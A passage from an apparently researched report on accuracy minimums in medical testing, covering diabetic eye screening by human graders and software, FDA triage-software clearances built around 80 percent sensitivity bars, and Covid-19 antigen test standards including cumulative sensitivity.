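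Norwegian optometrists did worse when Sundling, Gulbrandsen and Straand (2013), in *Sensitivity and specificity of Norwegian optometrists' evaluation of diabetic retinopathy*, asked 74 of them to evaluate single photographs. They recognised retinopathy in 67 percent of 518 readings of affected eyes and correctly cleared 84 percent of 518 readings of unaffected ones. Both figures fall well short of the British standard, which the study used as its benchmark. The consequences for patients would have been somewhat milder than the sensitivity suggests, because in 41 of the 170 readings that missed the retinopathy, the optometrists said they would still have sent a report or referral to a general practitioner. In 113, or 22 percent of all the readings of affected eyes, they would have arranged nothing beyond routine follow-up.

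The lowest figures come from a new service. *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam* (Curran, Congdon and colleagues, 2022) compared 14 newly trained graders with a British-certified optometrist. Graders at all three levels of seniority found only about 42 percent of patients with any retinopathy. After further training, six of them graded photographs of another 115 patients. The first-level group, which had at first been mostly nurses, found 87 percent, but the senior ophthalmologist found 51 percent.

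Curran and colleagues suggest that the British requirements may not suit poorer countries, where more people have untreated cataracts that cloud the photographs, and where nurses rather than professional photographers take them. These conditions explain why a service might fall short of the requirements, but they do not make a missed case less harmful. A better argument for a lower minimum is that the alternative in such places may be no examination at all. Vietnam has 14 ophthalmologists per million people, compared with 49 in the United Kingdom.

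### Software, and the severity of what it misses

English graders place each patient in one of several categories. Patients with background retinopathy, the mildest, return for the next routine screening. Three findings, which graders call referable disease, are serious enough for referral to a hospital: pre-proliferative retinopathy, with widespread damage to the vessels; proliferative retinopathy, in which fragile new vessels grow and may bleed or detach the retina; and maculopathy, damage near the centre of vision.

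The danger of a missed case depends on how severe the patient's retinopathy is. Scanlon puts the chance that untreated retinopathy will become proliferative within a year at 6.2 percent for mild disease, 11.3 percent for moderate, 20.7 percent for moderately severe and between 44 and 55 percent for severe. A person with mild disease whom a grader wrongly clears will probably come to no harm before the next yearly photograph, but a person with severe disease has about an even chance of progressing to the proliferative stage by then. Some patients now wait two years between tests.

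A single sensitivity figure for referable disease does not show how severe the missed cases are. *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography* (Goatman, Charnley and colleagues, 2011) covers 8,271 screening episodes in south London, of which 587 had referable disease. These comprised 395 cases of maculopathy without the more severe forms of retinopathy, 131 pre-proliferative cases and 61 proliferative cases. A tool that missed every proliferative case and caught everything else would have a sensitivity of 89.6 percent. It would be much more dangerous than a tool that missed 117 of the maculopathy cases and caught everything else, although the second tool's sensitivity would be only 80.1 percent.

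Programs that read retinal photographs are usually best at finding the severe forms. Goatman and colleagues tested the program iGrading in four configurations, and each flagged all 192 severe cases. An English evaluation of another program, EyeArt version 2.1, covered 30,405 consecutive screening episodes from London and Gloucestershire. EyeArt flagged all 462 severe cases among them.

The largest comparison is *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), by Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues. They invited 25 manufacturers to have their software tested, and eight agreed. They ran all eight systems on 1.2 million images from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London. None of the manufacturers had used these images to develop their products.

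| Disease, by final human grade | iGrading, four configurations (Goatman and colleagues) | EyeArt 2.1 | Eight systems (Rudnicka and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maculopathy with milder retinopathy | 97.5–99.0% | 98.3% | 79.5–98.3% |
| Pre-proliferative retinopathy | 100% | 100% | 96.7–99.8% |
| Proliferative retinopathy | 100% | 100% | 95.8–99.5% |
| All referable disease | 98.3–99.3% | 95.7%, including unreadable images | 83.7–98.7% |

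All eight systems exceed the Exeter minimum of 80 percent sensitivity for referable disease. The English programme now requires its human graders to achieve a sensitivity above 85 percent, which the weakest system would fail. Its specificity requirement, above 80 percent, is lower than Exeter's. The first human graders also miss some of the most serious cases. Rudnicka and colleagues found that they flagged 96.4 percent of 5,773 cases of active proliferative retinopathy in two London programmes, and only 91.7 percent among patients aged 75 or over.

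These high figures are not comparable with the 80.2 percent from the 2003 photography study. That study used a fuller set of photographs as its reference standard, so disease that the ordinary pair did not show counted as missed. The software studies used the final human grade of the same photographs, so they did not count disease that was not visible in them. This method also overstates the first grader's accuracy, because someone else checks only 10 percent of the photographs that the first grader judges normal. If the first grader overlooks a case and the software flags it, the result is usually recorded as a false alarm by the software.

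The maculopathy cases that software misses may also be open to dispute. Goatman and colleagues sent images of 32 disputed eyes, mixed with others, to graders elsewhere in England, and counted an eye as referable only if at least 8 of 11 senior graders agreed. By that test the software had missed 14 eyes with maculopathy and two unreadable ones, but the senior graders were unanimous on only six of the 16. Hospital records were available for 11 of the 14 patients with maculopathy, and one of those 11 had laser treatment, ten months after the screening.

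The systems differ much more in their false alarms. Of every 1,000 people with no visible retinopathy, the most selective of the eight would have flagged 43 and the least selective 614. Within a single product, the rate varied by up to 44 percentage points between patient groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity or deprivation. EyeArt 2.1 correctly cleared 68 percent of the people with no retinopathy, but its specificity falls to 54 percent if people with mild disease that needs no referral also count as negatives.

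EyeArt's specificity of 54 percent clearly fails the Exeter standard, but that standard was meant for a test that decides who goes to hospital. EyeArt would decide only whose photographs a human must grade. It would have sent about half of the episodes to a human, halving the grading work. A triage test can have a low specificity because a false alarm only takes up a grader's time.

When Goatman and colleagues ran iGrading on two photographs per eye instead of one, it found five more cases of maculopathy but also flagged another 688 patients who did not need referral. The outside graders in the same study took about two minutes per eye. At that speed, grading the extra patients would take about 45 hours, or nine hours for each additional case found.

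### Photographs that nobody can read

Some photographs are too poor to grade, often because a cataract clouds the view. Researchers can leave these patients out, count them as flagged or count them as missed, and the choice changes the measured sensitivity. Suppose 100 patients have referable disease, ten of them have unreadable photographs, and a grader finds the disease in 72 of the other 90. Sensitivity is 80 percent if the ten are left out, 82 percent if they count as flagged and 72 percent if they count as missed.

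Specificity depends even more on how unreadable photographs are counted. Suppose a service also photographs 900 people without the disease, cannot read 45 of the photographs and correctly clears 812 of the rest. Leaving out the 45 gives a specificity of 95 percent, and counting them as positive gives 90 percent. Scanlon reports that studies have met the 95 percent target when they did not count ungradable images as positive, and that the target was harder to meet when they did.

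The Exeter figures are therefore hard to reconcile. A service may have up to 5 percent technical failures, but if failures are as common among healthy people as among others, and all count as positive, those failures use up the whole allowance for false alarms. In the study of 1,549 people, a single photograph taken without eye drops was unreadable in 19.7 percent. If those failures were counted the same way, even perfect graders could not have achieved a specificity much above 80 percent.

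Leaving out patients with unreadable photographs makes the results look better. It also makes the sample younger, since Scanlon finds a strong link between age and poor images. The Welsh figures include only patients with good or excellent slides of both eyes. In England, patients with unreadable photographs are then examined with a slit lamp, a microscope for the eye, so counting them as flagged reflects what happens to them. How to count patients without a usable result is also a question for tools that sometimes give no answer, as some autism tools do.

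That way of counting works only if the grader or program notices that a photograph is unreadable. Curran and colleagues counted this as part of the task, and the graders often failed at it. After retraining, their sensitivity for referable retinopathy or maculopathy ranged from 40 to 61.5 percent with unreadable photographs included, and from 55.6 to 90 percent without. EyeArt had the same weakness on a smaller scale. Its overall sensitivity was 95.7 percent, but its sensitivity for the three kinds of referable disease was 98.3, 100 and 100 percent. The difference can only come from photographs that human graders found unreadable and the software cleared as normal.

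### American trials with other targets

IDx-DR is an American program that examines retinal photographs in a family doctor's clinic and returns a result without a specialist. Its developers set targets of 85 percent sensitivity and 82.5 percent specificity before they had results from its pivotal trial, the main study supporting its approval. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Real-Life Advantages of the MONA.health Artificial Intelligence Software* later used the same targets to judge a different program. Review of Ophthalmology's *Ophthalmologists in the machine* reports that IDx-DR achieved 87 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity. The trial also had a target for what the developer calls diagnosability, the share of patients for whom the program produces a valid result, so that a program could not look accurate by refusing difficult photographs.

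These targets set sensitivity five percentage points higher than the Exeter figures and allow a false-alarm rate 12.5 points higher. Among 1,000 people of whom 100 have the disease, a tool that only just met the American targets would find 85 cases and raise about 158 false alarms, while one that only just met the Exeter targets would find 80 and raise 45. That is about 23 extra false alarms for each extra case found. IDx-DR would have met the Exeter standard for sensitivity but not for specificity.

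The trial also counted as disease anything more than mild retinopathy, which under the international classification calls for an ophthalmologist's examination. Scanlon describes that as too early a point for referral in the English programme. Some of the patients missed at 87 percent sensitivity may therefore be ones an English service would not have referred anyway.

A second American program, AEYE-DS, had goals of 82 percent sensitivity and 87 percent specificity in its first study. According to *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, it achieved 93 and 91 percent, with lower confidence bounds of 83.3 and 88.2 percent, also above the goals. The program produced a result for 99 percent of participants. A study with a handheld camera found a sensitivity of 92 percent, but the lower bound was 79 percent, below the first study's goal.

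### The decision for British screening

The UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC) advises ministers on which screening programmes to run and how. It is considering whether software could replace the first human grader, so it compares the software with that grader and has not used 80 percent as its test.

In 2021 the committee judged the evidence promising but insufficient. The review it commissioned found signs that EyeArt 2.1 was safe and cost-effective. But no trial or prospective cohort study had compared patients' outcomes under human and automated grading, the results might not apply elsewhere, and the economic studies lacked long-term data. Scotland was already using the program iGradingM to decide which photographs its first graders should see.

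The committee had the evidence reviewed again after a new proposal in 2024. UK NSC's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026) concludes that some but not all systems meet the committee's criteria for accuracy. Three of them (EyeArt 3.0, EyeCheckup AI and a system from NEC) were about as sensitive as human graders for referable disease, including across age and ethnic groups, but less specific. Only one study, from England, made this comparison for referable disease by grade and by patient group. The review found that the criteria for clinical effectiveness and cost-effectiveness were not met, and that there had been no British economic study since 2020. It suggests that the three systems may be better suited to deciding which photographs the first grader sees, as in Scotland, than to replacing that grader.

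In May 2026 the committee still did not recommend automated grading. It opened a consultation on the review, which proposes trying the better systems in working NHS services to measure their effect on patients, staff and costs (UK NSC, 2026). Responses were due by 3 August 2026, and the committee planned to consider them before updating its recommendation.

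## Triage software for scans: passing a fixed bar in US device review

In Scotland, software decides which eye photographs a human grader sees. By contrast, the triage software that American hospitals buy for X-rays and CT scans changes only how soon a doctor looks. It checks each new scan for an urgent finding, such as a collapsed lung or a blocked artery in the brain. If it detects one, it alerts a specialist or moves the scan up the radiologist's queue. Radiologists still read every scan, so a patient whose urgent finding the software misses loses the chance of an earlier reading but should still get the diagnosis.

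A company needs the FDA's permission to sell triage software for scans. Most companies try to show that sensitivity and specificity are both above 80 percent, or in some cases 85 percent, by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain. Neither figure appears in the regulation.

### The first program and its successors

The first product of this kind was Viz.AI's ContaCT, which the FDA authorised in February 2018. It examines CT angiograms, which are scans of the arteries, from people with a suspected stroke. If a large artery in the brain looks blocked, it sends an alert to a neurovascular specialist's phone. Without the software, the specialist usually hears of the case only after a radiologist has read the scan and called.

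The agency's decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, compares the two kinds of error qualitatively. A false alarm takes a little of the specialist's time. When the software misses a case, it sends no alert and the patient follows the usual route, so the agency saw no added risk.

Viz.AI ran the program on 300 past scans. For 44 of the blockages it found, the hospital's report recorded when the radiologist had called the specialist. The call came 59 minutes after the scan on average, whereas the program took about 7 minutes, and it was faster in 42 of the 44 cases. The summary cites an estimate that each minute saved before treatment gives a patient 4.2 more days of healthy life. By that estimate, saving 51 minutes would add about seven months, but only if the operation also started 51 minutes earlier. Viz.AI could not test that, because these patients had already been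 treated.

This reasoning does not lead to a minimum of 80 percent. A program that found only half of the blockages would still get help sooner to half of the patients, though some of its phone alerts would be false alarms.

The argument that a miss adds no risk is weaker for software that reorders a queue. Suppose 100 scans are waiting, 10 of them urgent, and a program about as accurate as ContaCT flags 9 of the urgent scans and 9 others. The flagged scans go first, so on average a flagged urgent scan moves from about 50th place to about 10th, while the missed one moves back to about 60th. The FDA lists this kind of delay among the risks of triage software. Annalise, an Australian company, promises in its FDA filing that its chest X-ray program never lowers a scan's priority, but a scan still waits longer when others overtake it.

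ContaCT had no predecessor on the market, so the FDA reviewed it under a procedure for new types of device and created a regulation for the type. The FDA's announcement explained that later triage programs could use the quicker 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. FDA (2020), the order that codified the regulation, argues that the lighter route improves patients' access to useful inventions, in part by reducing the burden on companies.

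### Where the figures come from

The regulation requires a company to show that its software provides "effective triage", by an "appropriate measure" of clinical effectiveness. The company must also test the software by itself and include enough cases from important groups of patients and types of scanner. The regulation sets no minimum for any measure of accuracy.

The FDA has two guidance documents on software that marks suspicious spots on images, and both exclude triage programs. One of them, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), recommends that makers of excluded devices ask the agency what evidence it expects.

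The figure of 0.95 comes from a database entry and refers to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a program scores a randomly chosen positive scan higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The FDA assigns each type of device a product code, and FDA's *Product Classification* describes software with the code QFM as establishing effective triage through high sensitivity and specificity, ">95% AUC". The entry for QAS, a second code under the same regulation, is almost identical but lacks that sentence. ContaCT has the code QAS, and its AUC was 0.91.

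The difference between the database entries suggests that high accuracy can substitute for evidence of time saved. Viz.AI compared its alerts with radiologists' calls. For its 2023 spinal fracture program, which has the code QFM, Annalise reported only that the software took 30 seconds to process an image, and relied on accuracy for its argument. Its summary repeats the wording of the database entry almost exactly. The program's AUC was 0.954, with a confidence interval from 0.939 to 0.968, so the estimate was above 0.95 but the lower bound was not.

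The 85 percent minimum appears in successive products. Lunit, a Korean company, obtained clearance in 2021 for a program that looks for collapsed lungs and for fluid around the lungs. Innolitics lists its criteria as an AUC above 0.95 and lower confidence bounds above 85 percent for both sensitivity and specificity. In an earlier internal test, Lunit had required only sensitivity and specificity above 80 percent. A later chest X-ray program had the same 85 percent bounds and used Lunit's product as its predicate.

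Elsewhere 80 percent is the usual figure, and companies adopt it as their own goal. According to Innolitics, Viz.AI did so for a program that looks for bleeding in the brain. Aidoc required a lower confidence bound of 80 percent on both measures for a version of its BriefCase-Triage software that the FDA cleared in May 2025. Innolitics reports that the company behind cmTriage, which sorts mammograms, instead took its minimum sensitivity of 80 percent from a benchmark of American breast screening, so that figure ultimately reflects how well radiologists do.

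| Program | Minimum | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContaCT, blocked brain artery | blacked out in the FDA's summary | 87.8% (81.2–92.5) | 89.6% (83.7–93.9) |
| Viz ICH, bleeding in the brain | 80% | 93% (87–97) | 90% (84–94) |
| Lunit, collapsed lung | lower bound above 85% | 88.9% (85.6–92.2) | 90.5% (88.2–92.8) |
| cmTriage, breast cancer | 80% for sensitivity | 86.9% (83.6–90.2) | 88.5% (86.4–90.7) |
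| BriefCase-Triage, May 2025 | lower bound of 80% | 92.7% (88.2–95.8) | 92.8% (89.2–95.4) |

ContaCT's lower bounds would both have met an 80 percent minimum, but the FDA withheld the goals that Viz.AI had to meet.

The 80 percent bar is a custom with exceptions. In May 2026 the FDA cleared a version of BriefCase-Triage for CT angiograms of the head. Innolitics reports a sensitivity of 81.4 percent (interval 71.6 to 89) and a specificity of 85.5 percent (interval 78 to 91.2). Both estimates are above 80 percent, but both lower bounds are below it. The law requires equivalence to a predicate, and the agency can find a product equivalent without holding it to the bound that most companies use.

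### What the lower-bound rule demands

A rule that applies the floor to the lower confidence bound protects patients against a lucky test. If a program's true sensitivity is exactly 80 percent, it has at most a 2.5 percent chance of producing a 95 percent interval that lies wholly above 80. A company therefore needs a program that is better than the floor and enough positive scans to prove it. With *f* for the floor and *s* for the true sensitivity, the number of positive scans needed is approximately:

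positive scans = (1.96 × √(*f* × (1 − *f*)) + 0.84 × √(*s* × (1 − *s*)))² ÷ (*s* − *f*)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 2.5 percent risk of passing a program that is only at the floor. The 0.84 corresponds to an 80 percent chance that a program with sensitivity *s* will pass. For a floor of 80 percent and a true sensitivity of 90 percent, the top of the fraction is (0.784 + 0.252)², or about 1.073. Dividing by the square of the gap, 0.01, and rounding up gives 108 positive scans. If the true sensitivity is 85 percent, the gap is half as wide and the company needs about 470 positive scans.

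Raising the floor also increases the number of positive scans needed. A program with a true sensitivity of 90 percent needs about 363 to show that it is above 85 percent, more than three times as many as to show that it is above 80 percent. Judging by the width of its confidence intervals, Lunit used about 350 for each of its two findings.

A program therefore has to show a sensitivity above the floor in its test, by a margin that depends on the size of the test. The table gives exact calculations for a floor of 80 percent.

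| Positive scans in the test | Number the program must find | Chance of passing if true sensitivity is 85% | Chance of passing if true sensitivity is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46 (92%) | 11% | 43% |
| 108 | 95 (88%) | 24% | 81% |
| 200 | 172 (86%) | 39% | 97% |
| 470 | 394 (84%) | 78% | over 99% |

A program with 85 percent sensitivity tested on 470 positive scans is more likely to pass than a more sensitive one tested on only 50. ContaCT was tested on about 150 positive scans, and three more misses would have taken the lower bound of its sensitivity estimate below 80 percent. The rule favors companies that can collect many cases, which is easier for common findings than for rare ones.

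The program must also pass on specificity, which is measured on negative scans. With 108 positive and 108 negative scans, a program whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 90 percent has an 80 percent chance of passing on each measure but only about a 64 percent chance of passing both. A company can easily collect more negative scans to improve its odds.

### Why half the scans in a test may be positive

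If 1 percent of patients have the finding, a company that tested its program on consecutive patients would need about 10,800 patients to collect 108 positive scans, and about 47,000 to collect 470. The FDA acknowledges in its guidance on detection software that a trial in ordinary practice may be impractical when a disease is very rare. Companies therefore search hospital archives for positive scans and add a convenient number of negative ones, a practice researchers call enrichment.

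These test sets have a far higher share of positives than a hospital would see. About half of ContaCT's 300 scans were positive. Annalise's test for spinal fractures had 272 positives among 589 X-rays, or 46 percent. cmTriage's test had 400 cancers among 1,255 mammograms. A pneumothorax (collapsed lung) program listed in RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a regulatory handbook, had 139 positives among 619.

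Enriching a test set with positive cases raises the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, but does not by itself change sensitivity or specificity. About 89 percent of ContaCT's alerts would be correct in a test set that is half positive, compared with about 48 percent if 10 percent of patients had a blocked artery and about 8 percent if 1 percent did. The positive predictive value reported for the May 2026 version of BriefCase-Triage is 38.4 percent, which fits a prevalence of about 10 percent. For a hospital with a similar prevalence, that figure is more useful than one from the test set itself.

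The way a company picks the scans can also change sensitivity and specificity. Viz.AI left out scans with metal in the brain, missing slices, slices thicker than 0.625 millimetres or no visible contrast dye. Its 87.8 percent therefore applies to technically good scans, much as some eye-screening results apply only to readable photographs. The negative scans in the cmTriage test were all normal mammograms. A real queue also contains benign lumps and other findings that can look like cancer. These scans are the most likely to cause false alarms, as pneumonia X-rays did for a tuberculosis model in the audit by Akhtar and colleagues.

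### When a frozen cut-off meets new scans

A company usually fixes the cut-off before running the test it submits to the FDA. ContaCT, for example, sends an alert when the visible length of artery is less than 60 millimetres. The test measures how the cut-off performs at the hospitals that supplied scans (two in ContaCT's case), but other hospitals may have different scanners, settings and patients.

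The study of single CT slices mentioned earlier, by Ghosal, Ghosal and Lou (2026), shows how badly a fixed cut-off can perform on new patients. They took an existing program for reading head scans and added simulated noise to the images. On a validation set of 10 patients with strokes, they chose the highest cut-off that still caught 90 percent of the slices with stroke damage. When they applied it unchanged to 10 other patients, sensitivity was always above the target, at 97.9 to 100 percent depending on the noise, but specificity was only 4.9 to 37.4 percent. On scans of 52 patients from a different collection, the same cut-offs gave sensitivities of 89 to 96 percent and specificities of 7 to 36 percent. The program is not on sale, and the researchers did not know what data it had been trained on.

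Newly trained models did better than the old program. With cut-offs chosen in the same way, they had sensitivities of about 94 to 95 percent and specificities of 62 to 73 percent on the 10 test patients. The training and test data came from the same collection, which may explain much of the improvement. Both the old program and the new models would have missed the 80 percent minimum for specificity that most triage companies also adopt.

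Sensitivity can also fall, as it did when the chest X-ray classifiers tested by Chapagai and colleagues moved to Stanford. *Cyst-X* (Pan, Durak and colleagues, 2025) found a likely cause of such failures in a benchmark for a different task, judging from MRI scans whether pancreatic cysts are likely to become cancer. The benchmark used data from 764 patients at seven medical centres. Federated learning, which trains a model without moving images between hospitals, gave an average AUC of 71.0 percent, calculated separately for each centre the model had not seen. A model trained on images pooled from the other centres averaged almost the same, 71.2 percent.

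When the researchers pooled the patients from all seven centres and calculated a single AUC, the federated model fell to 62.4 percent, while the other model reached 77.5 percent. The federated models could still rank patients within a hospital about as well, but the same score meant a different level of risk from one hospital to the next. A cut-off that catches most of the dangerous cysts at one hospital may therefore miss many at another where scores run lower, even if the AUC is the same at both.

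A product that has passed the FDA's AUC criterion can have the same problem. An AUC of 0.95 measures how well the software ranks scans, but a hospital receives alerts based on a single cut-off. The regulation gives some protection by requiring cases from different groups and scanners. Annalise's 2025 submission, for example, covered 3,252 X-rays from four American hospital networks and ten makes of equipment (FDA (2025)). If a test leaves a gap, the FDA may accept a warning on the label. The label for the fracture finding states that the test included only upright patients and that accuracy may differ for those lying down.

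Annalise ran that 2025 test on X-rays it had collected for earlier submissions. The program's AUC for spinal fractures was 0.972, up from 0.954 in 2023. The program may well have improved, and the company kept the test images out of its training data. But new scans would be a stronger test, because a developer that has seen how an earlier version did on a set of scans has some idea of what would raise the score on that set.

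### The case for a shared bar

The best argument for a common minimum is that companies can plan for it. A developer that knows it must show a lower bound above 80 percent can calculate how many positive scans it needs, such as 108 or 470 depending on the sensitivity it expects, and decide whether the program is ready before paying radiologists to label them. If the FDA instead decided afterwards what was good enough, each company would risk an expensive test without knowing the required result. The agency would also have to argue about the value of a missed case in every submission, and might reach different decisions on similar products.

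This argument would be stronger if the FDA published the figure. A newcomer has to work it out from other companies' summaries, which may be incomplete, or ask the agency. Companies also copy wording, as well as standards, from earlier summaries. For example, the summary for Annalise's 2025 chest X-ray program mistakenly concludes that it provides effective triage for "non-contrast brain CT studies".

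A common bar helps hospitals compare products only roughly, because each company picks its own scans. A program that scores 93 percent on clear cases may be no better than one that scores 88 percent on difficult ones. The eight eye-screening systems that Rudnicka and colleagues compared could be ranked because all of them read the same photographs. A common bar can also hide differences between the cut-offs available for one product. Annalise lets hospitals choose from 23 cut-offs for its five findings, and all 23 have lower bounds above 80 percent for both sensitivity and specificity. Eight would fail if the minimum were 85 percent. For a collapsed lung, the lowest cut-off has a sensitivity of 97.1 percent and a specificity of 88.2 percent, and the highest has 90.7 and 96.7 percent. If 2 percent of 1,000 patients had a collapsed lung, the lowest cut-off would find about one more of them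 than the highest and raise about 83 more false alarms.

A shared figure also ignores how much a delay matters. Viz.AI's alerts concern patients who lose brain tissue by the minute. Annalise's fracture alerts go to bone health clinics looking for older people with weak bones, and a delay of days may do little harm. If minimum sensitivities were based on consequences, the two programs would probably have very different ones. The benefit of a faster alert and the harm of a false one both depend on who receives it, but the predicate system compares products with each other and doesn't require anyone to estimate either.

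## Covid-19 antigen tests: 80 percent in one test or over several

Covid-19 antigen tests detect a protein of the virus on a swab, usually from the nose, and need no laboratory. They miss many infections that PCR finds, because PCR is a laboratory method that copies the virus's genetic material until there is enough to detect, so it can work with much less virus. The FDA's emergency standard for antigen tests used the same 80 percent sensitivity figure that is customary for triage software, but it required much less evidence that a test met the figure and allowed a less sensitive test to reach it through repeated use.

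### The emergency standard

The standard appears in FDA's *Template for Developers of Antigen Tests*, which advised companies on what to submit for emergency authorisation. The October 2021 version recommends a sensitivity of at least 80 percent for every type of sample, such as nasal swabs or saliva. It also recommends that the company collect at least 30 positive and 30 negative samples and compare its results with those of one of the more sensitive PCR tests. Companies could propose another approach.

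A test that found 24 of 30 infections would meet the 80 percent figure, with a confidence interval from about 63 to 90 percent. If the FDA had applied the floor to the lower confidence bound, as many makers of triage software do, the test would have had to find 29 of the 30. With only 30 infections, chance can easily lead to the wrong decision. A test with a true sensitivity of 70 percent has about a 16 percent chance of passing at 24 of 30, and one with a true sensitivity of 85 percent has about a 15 percent chance of failing. In an emergency, a regulator may reasonably accept that risk to get tests into use sooner.

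The result also depends on how much virus the positive samples contain. Where companies used stored samples, the FDA wanted about 10 to 20 percent of the positive samples to be low positives, in which PCR could only just detect the virus. Suppose an antigen test finds 10 percent of low positives and 94 percent of the others. Its sensitivity is 86 percent if a tenth of the positive samples are low positives and 77 percent if a fifth are. The FDA would have accepted either mix, but the test reaches 80 percent only with the first. The agency also told companies not to use a rapid antigen test to recruit infected people without symptoms, because it would select those with a lot of virus.

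Minimums for other kinds of Covid-19 test varied widely. Antibody tests detect the immune response to an infection in the blood, which takes days to develop. According to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Evaluation of an Immunochromatographic-Based IgM/IgG Antibody Assay*, South Korea required these tests to have a sensitivity of at least 80 percent, with a lower confidence bound of at least 70, and a specificity of at least 95 percent, with a lower bound of at least 90. Van Walle, Leitmeyer and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of the clinical performance*, found that Belgium, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had set higher minimum sensitivities, between 85 and 98 percent, by June 2020. For tests that confirm an infection from the virus's genetic material, the World Health Organization (WHO) asked for more than 95 percent in a draft profile.

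The European figures for antibody tests applied only to samples taken at least 15 days after symptoms began, when antibodies are easier to find. Timing can determine whether a test passes. The Korean product that Kim and colleagues evaluated detected 11 of 14 cases, or 79 percent, in samples from the first six days of symptoms, and all 116 in later samples.

A British government *Target Product Profile* for rapid tests comes closer to basing a minimum on the consequences of errors. It advises buyers to consider the decision a test will inform, the prevalence of infection and the consequences of false positives and false negatives, and accepts that some uses may need higher sensitivity or specificity than others.

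### Infected or infectious

PCR can detect the virus in people who carry so little of it that they are unlikely to infect anyone. Researchers often estimate the amount of virus from the cycle threshold, which is the number of rounds of copying PCR needs to detect it, so a lower threshold means more virus. Each round roughly doubles the material, so a difference of five cycles corresponds to about a 32-fold difference in the amount of virus.

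In 2020 the US health department bought 150 million BinaxNOW antigen tests, largely to help reopen schools, when there was little evidence of how well they worked in children without symptoms. *Evaluation of the Abbott BinaxNOW rapid antigen test for SARS-CoV-2 infection* later reported that BinaxNOW found 51 percent of the infections that PCR found in children without symptoms. Among children with a cycle threshold of 25 or less, who were probably infectious, it found 93.8 percent. BinaxNOW would therefore fall short of an 80 percent minimum if every infection counted, but meet it if only those in probably infectious children counted.

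A study at the University of Arizona, *SARS-CoV-2 Rapid Antigen Testing of Symptomatic and Asymptomatic Individuals*, had a similar result. The antigen test found fewer than half of the infections in people without symptoms, but 86 percent of those with a cycle threshold under 30, whom the researchers considered contagious. The cycle threshold is only an indirect sign of infectiousness, however, and the two studies set their cutoffs five cycles apart. Researchers can raise the measured sensitivity by counting only people with more virus.

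Even with every infection counted, BinaxNOW did far better in *High Sensitivity and NPV for BinaxNOW Rapid Antigen Test in Children*, a study at a mass testing site when the Delta variant was common. It detected 92.7 percent of infections (interval 82.4 to 98.0), with almost no difference between participants with and without symptoms. Infected participants without symptoms carried about as much virus as those with symptoms, whereas in Arizona they carried less. This may explain much of the gap between 51 and 93 percent. If so, an antigen test's sensitivity depends heavily on how much virus the tested people carry, and a company's choice of participants can affect it as much as the quality of the test.

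### The dispute over frequent testing

In 2020 Michael Mina, Roy Parker and Daniel Larremore argued that a testing programme should find infectious people soon enough to stop them infecting others, and that a fast test taken often could do this better than a more sensitive test taken rarely. They therefore thought that comparing one antigen test with one PCR test was the wrong way to judge a tool for controlling an epidemic.

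A simple calculation supports the argument for frequent antigen testing. Suppose that an infected person is infectious for six days and isolates as soon as a positive result arrives. A PCR test can detect the infection from two days before the infectious period, but the result takes two days. Taken every 14 days, it prevents about 1.3 infectious days on average. An antigen test that finds 90 percent of infectious people and gives an immediate result prevents about 4.2 if taken every three days. Most of the difference comes from how often people test. PCR every three days would prevent about 4.5 infectious days even with the delay, so the case for antigen tests holds only if they are cheap and convenient enough to use that often and PCR is not.

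The critics, including the British biostatistician Jon Deeks, worried about missed infections and the false reassurance of a negative result. The measured sensitivities, such as the 51 percent among American children, support the first concern. *Clinical Performance of Three Commercial SARS‐CoV‐2 Rapid Antigen Tests* reports that the Certest test found 79.7 percent of infections in people with symptoms and 52.2 percent in people without. Another test, Rapigen, found 48.7 and 28.6 percent, respectively.

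The study that supported BinaxNOW's ordinary clearance included 604 people, all with symptoms. According to the FDA summary in Innolitics' *BinaxNOW COVID-19 Ag Card* (2025), 412 of them tested negative, and PCR found the virus in 28 of those, or about one in 15. About one in three participants was infected, so a negative result lowered the risk a great deal. But a one-in-15 risk may still be too high for someone about to visit a frail relative.

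A low viral load is also less reassuring early in an infection than late in one. A person infected yesterday may be infectious tomorrow, but can have the same cycle threshold as a recovering person who may never be infectious again. A study that classes both as not infectious treats the antigen test's failure to detect the early infection as harmless. Frequent testing would catch many of these early cases, so the dispute is partly about whether people do test again.

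### What a second test adds

If a test's sensitivity was below 80 percent in a single use, the FDA's template allowed the company to show instead that repeated use found at least 80 percent of infections in total, a measure called cumulative sensitivity. The company had to provide clinical data for the interval it recommended between tests and explain how it would get people to test again, for example by selling tests in packs or providing an app.

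If each test finds a share *s* of infections, and its misses are independent of one another, then after *n* tests:

cumulative sensitivity = 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

A test that finds 60 percent of infections misses 40 percent. A second test finds 60 percent of those, or another 24 percent of all infections, for a total of 84 percent. By the same calculation, a test with 56 percent sensitivity would reach 80 percent in two uses, and one with 42 percent would reach it in three.

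If repeated tests are independent, the second test is as likely to find an infected person whom the first one missed as it is to find any infected person. Repeated tests are often not independent, because people with little virus are the most likely to be missed each time. Suppose that half of infected people carry a lot of virus and the test finds 95 percent of them, while the other half carry little and the test finds 25 percent of them. The sensitivity of one test is still 60 percent, but the sensitivity of repeated tests depends on whether the amount of virus each person carries changes between tests.

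| Assumption | One test | Two tests | Three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses are independent | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| The same half carry little virus every time | 60% | 72% | 79% |
| That half carry a lot of virus by the second test | 60% | 98% | over 99% |

Testing twice on the same day comes close to the middle row. Waiting 48 hours lets the virus multiply in people whose infections have just begun, so a second test can then find more infections than the formula predicts. Repeat testing helps much less with people who are recovering, because their viral load is falling. BinaxNOW's results fit this, though the numbers are small. It found 9 of 13 infections (69 percent) on the day symptoms began and 61 of 68 (90 percent) on the next day.

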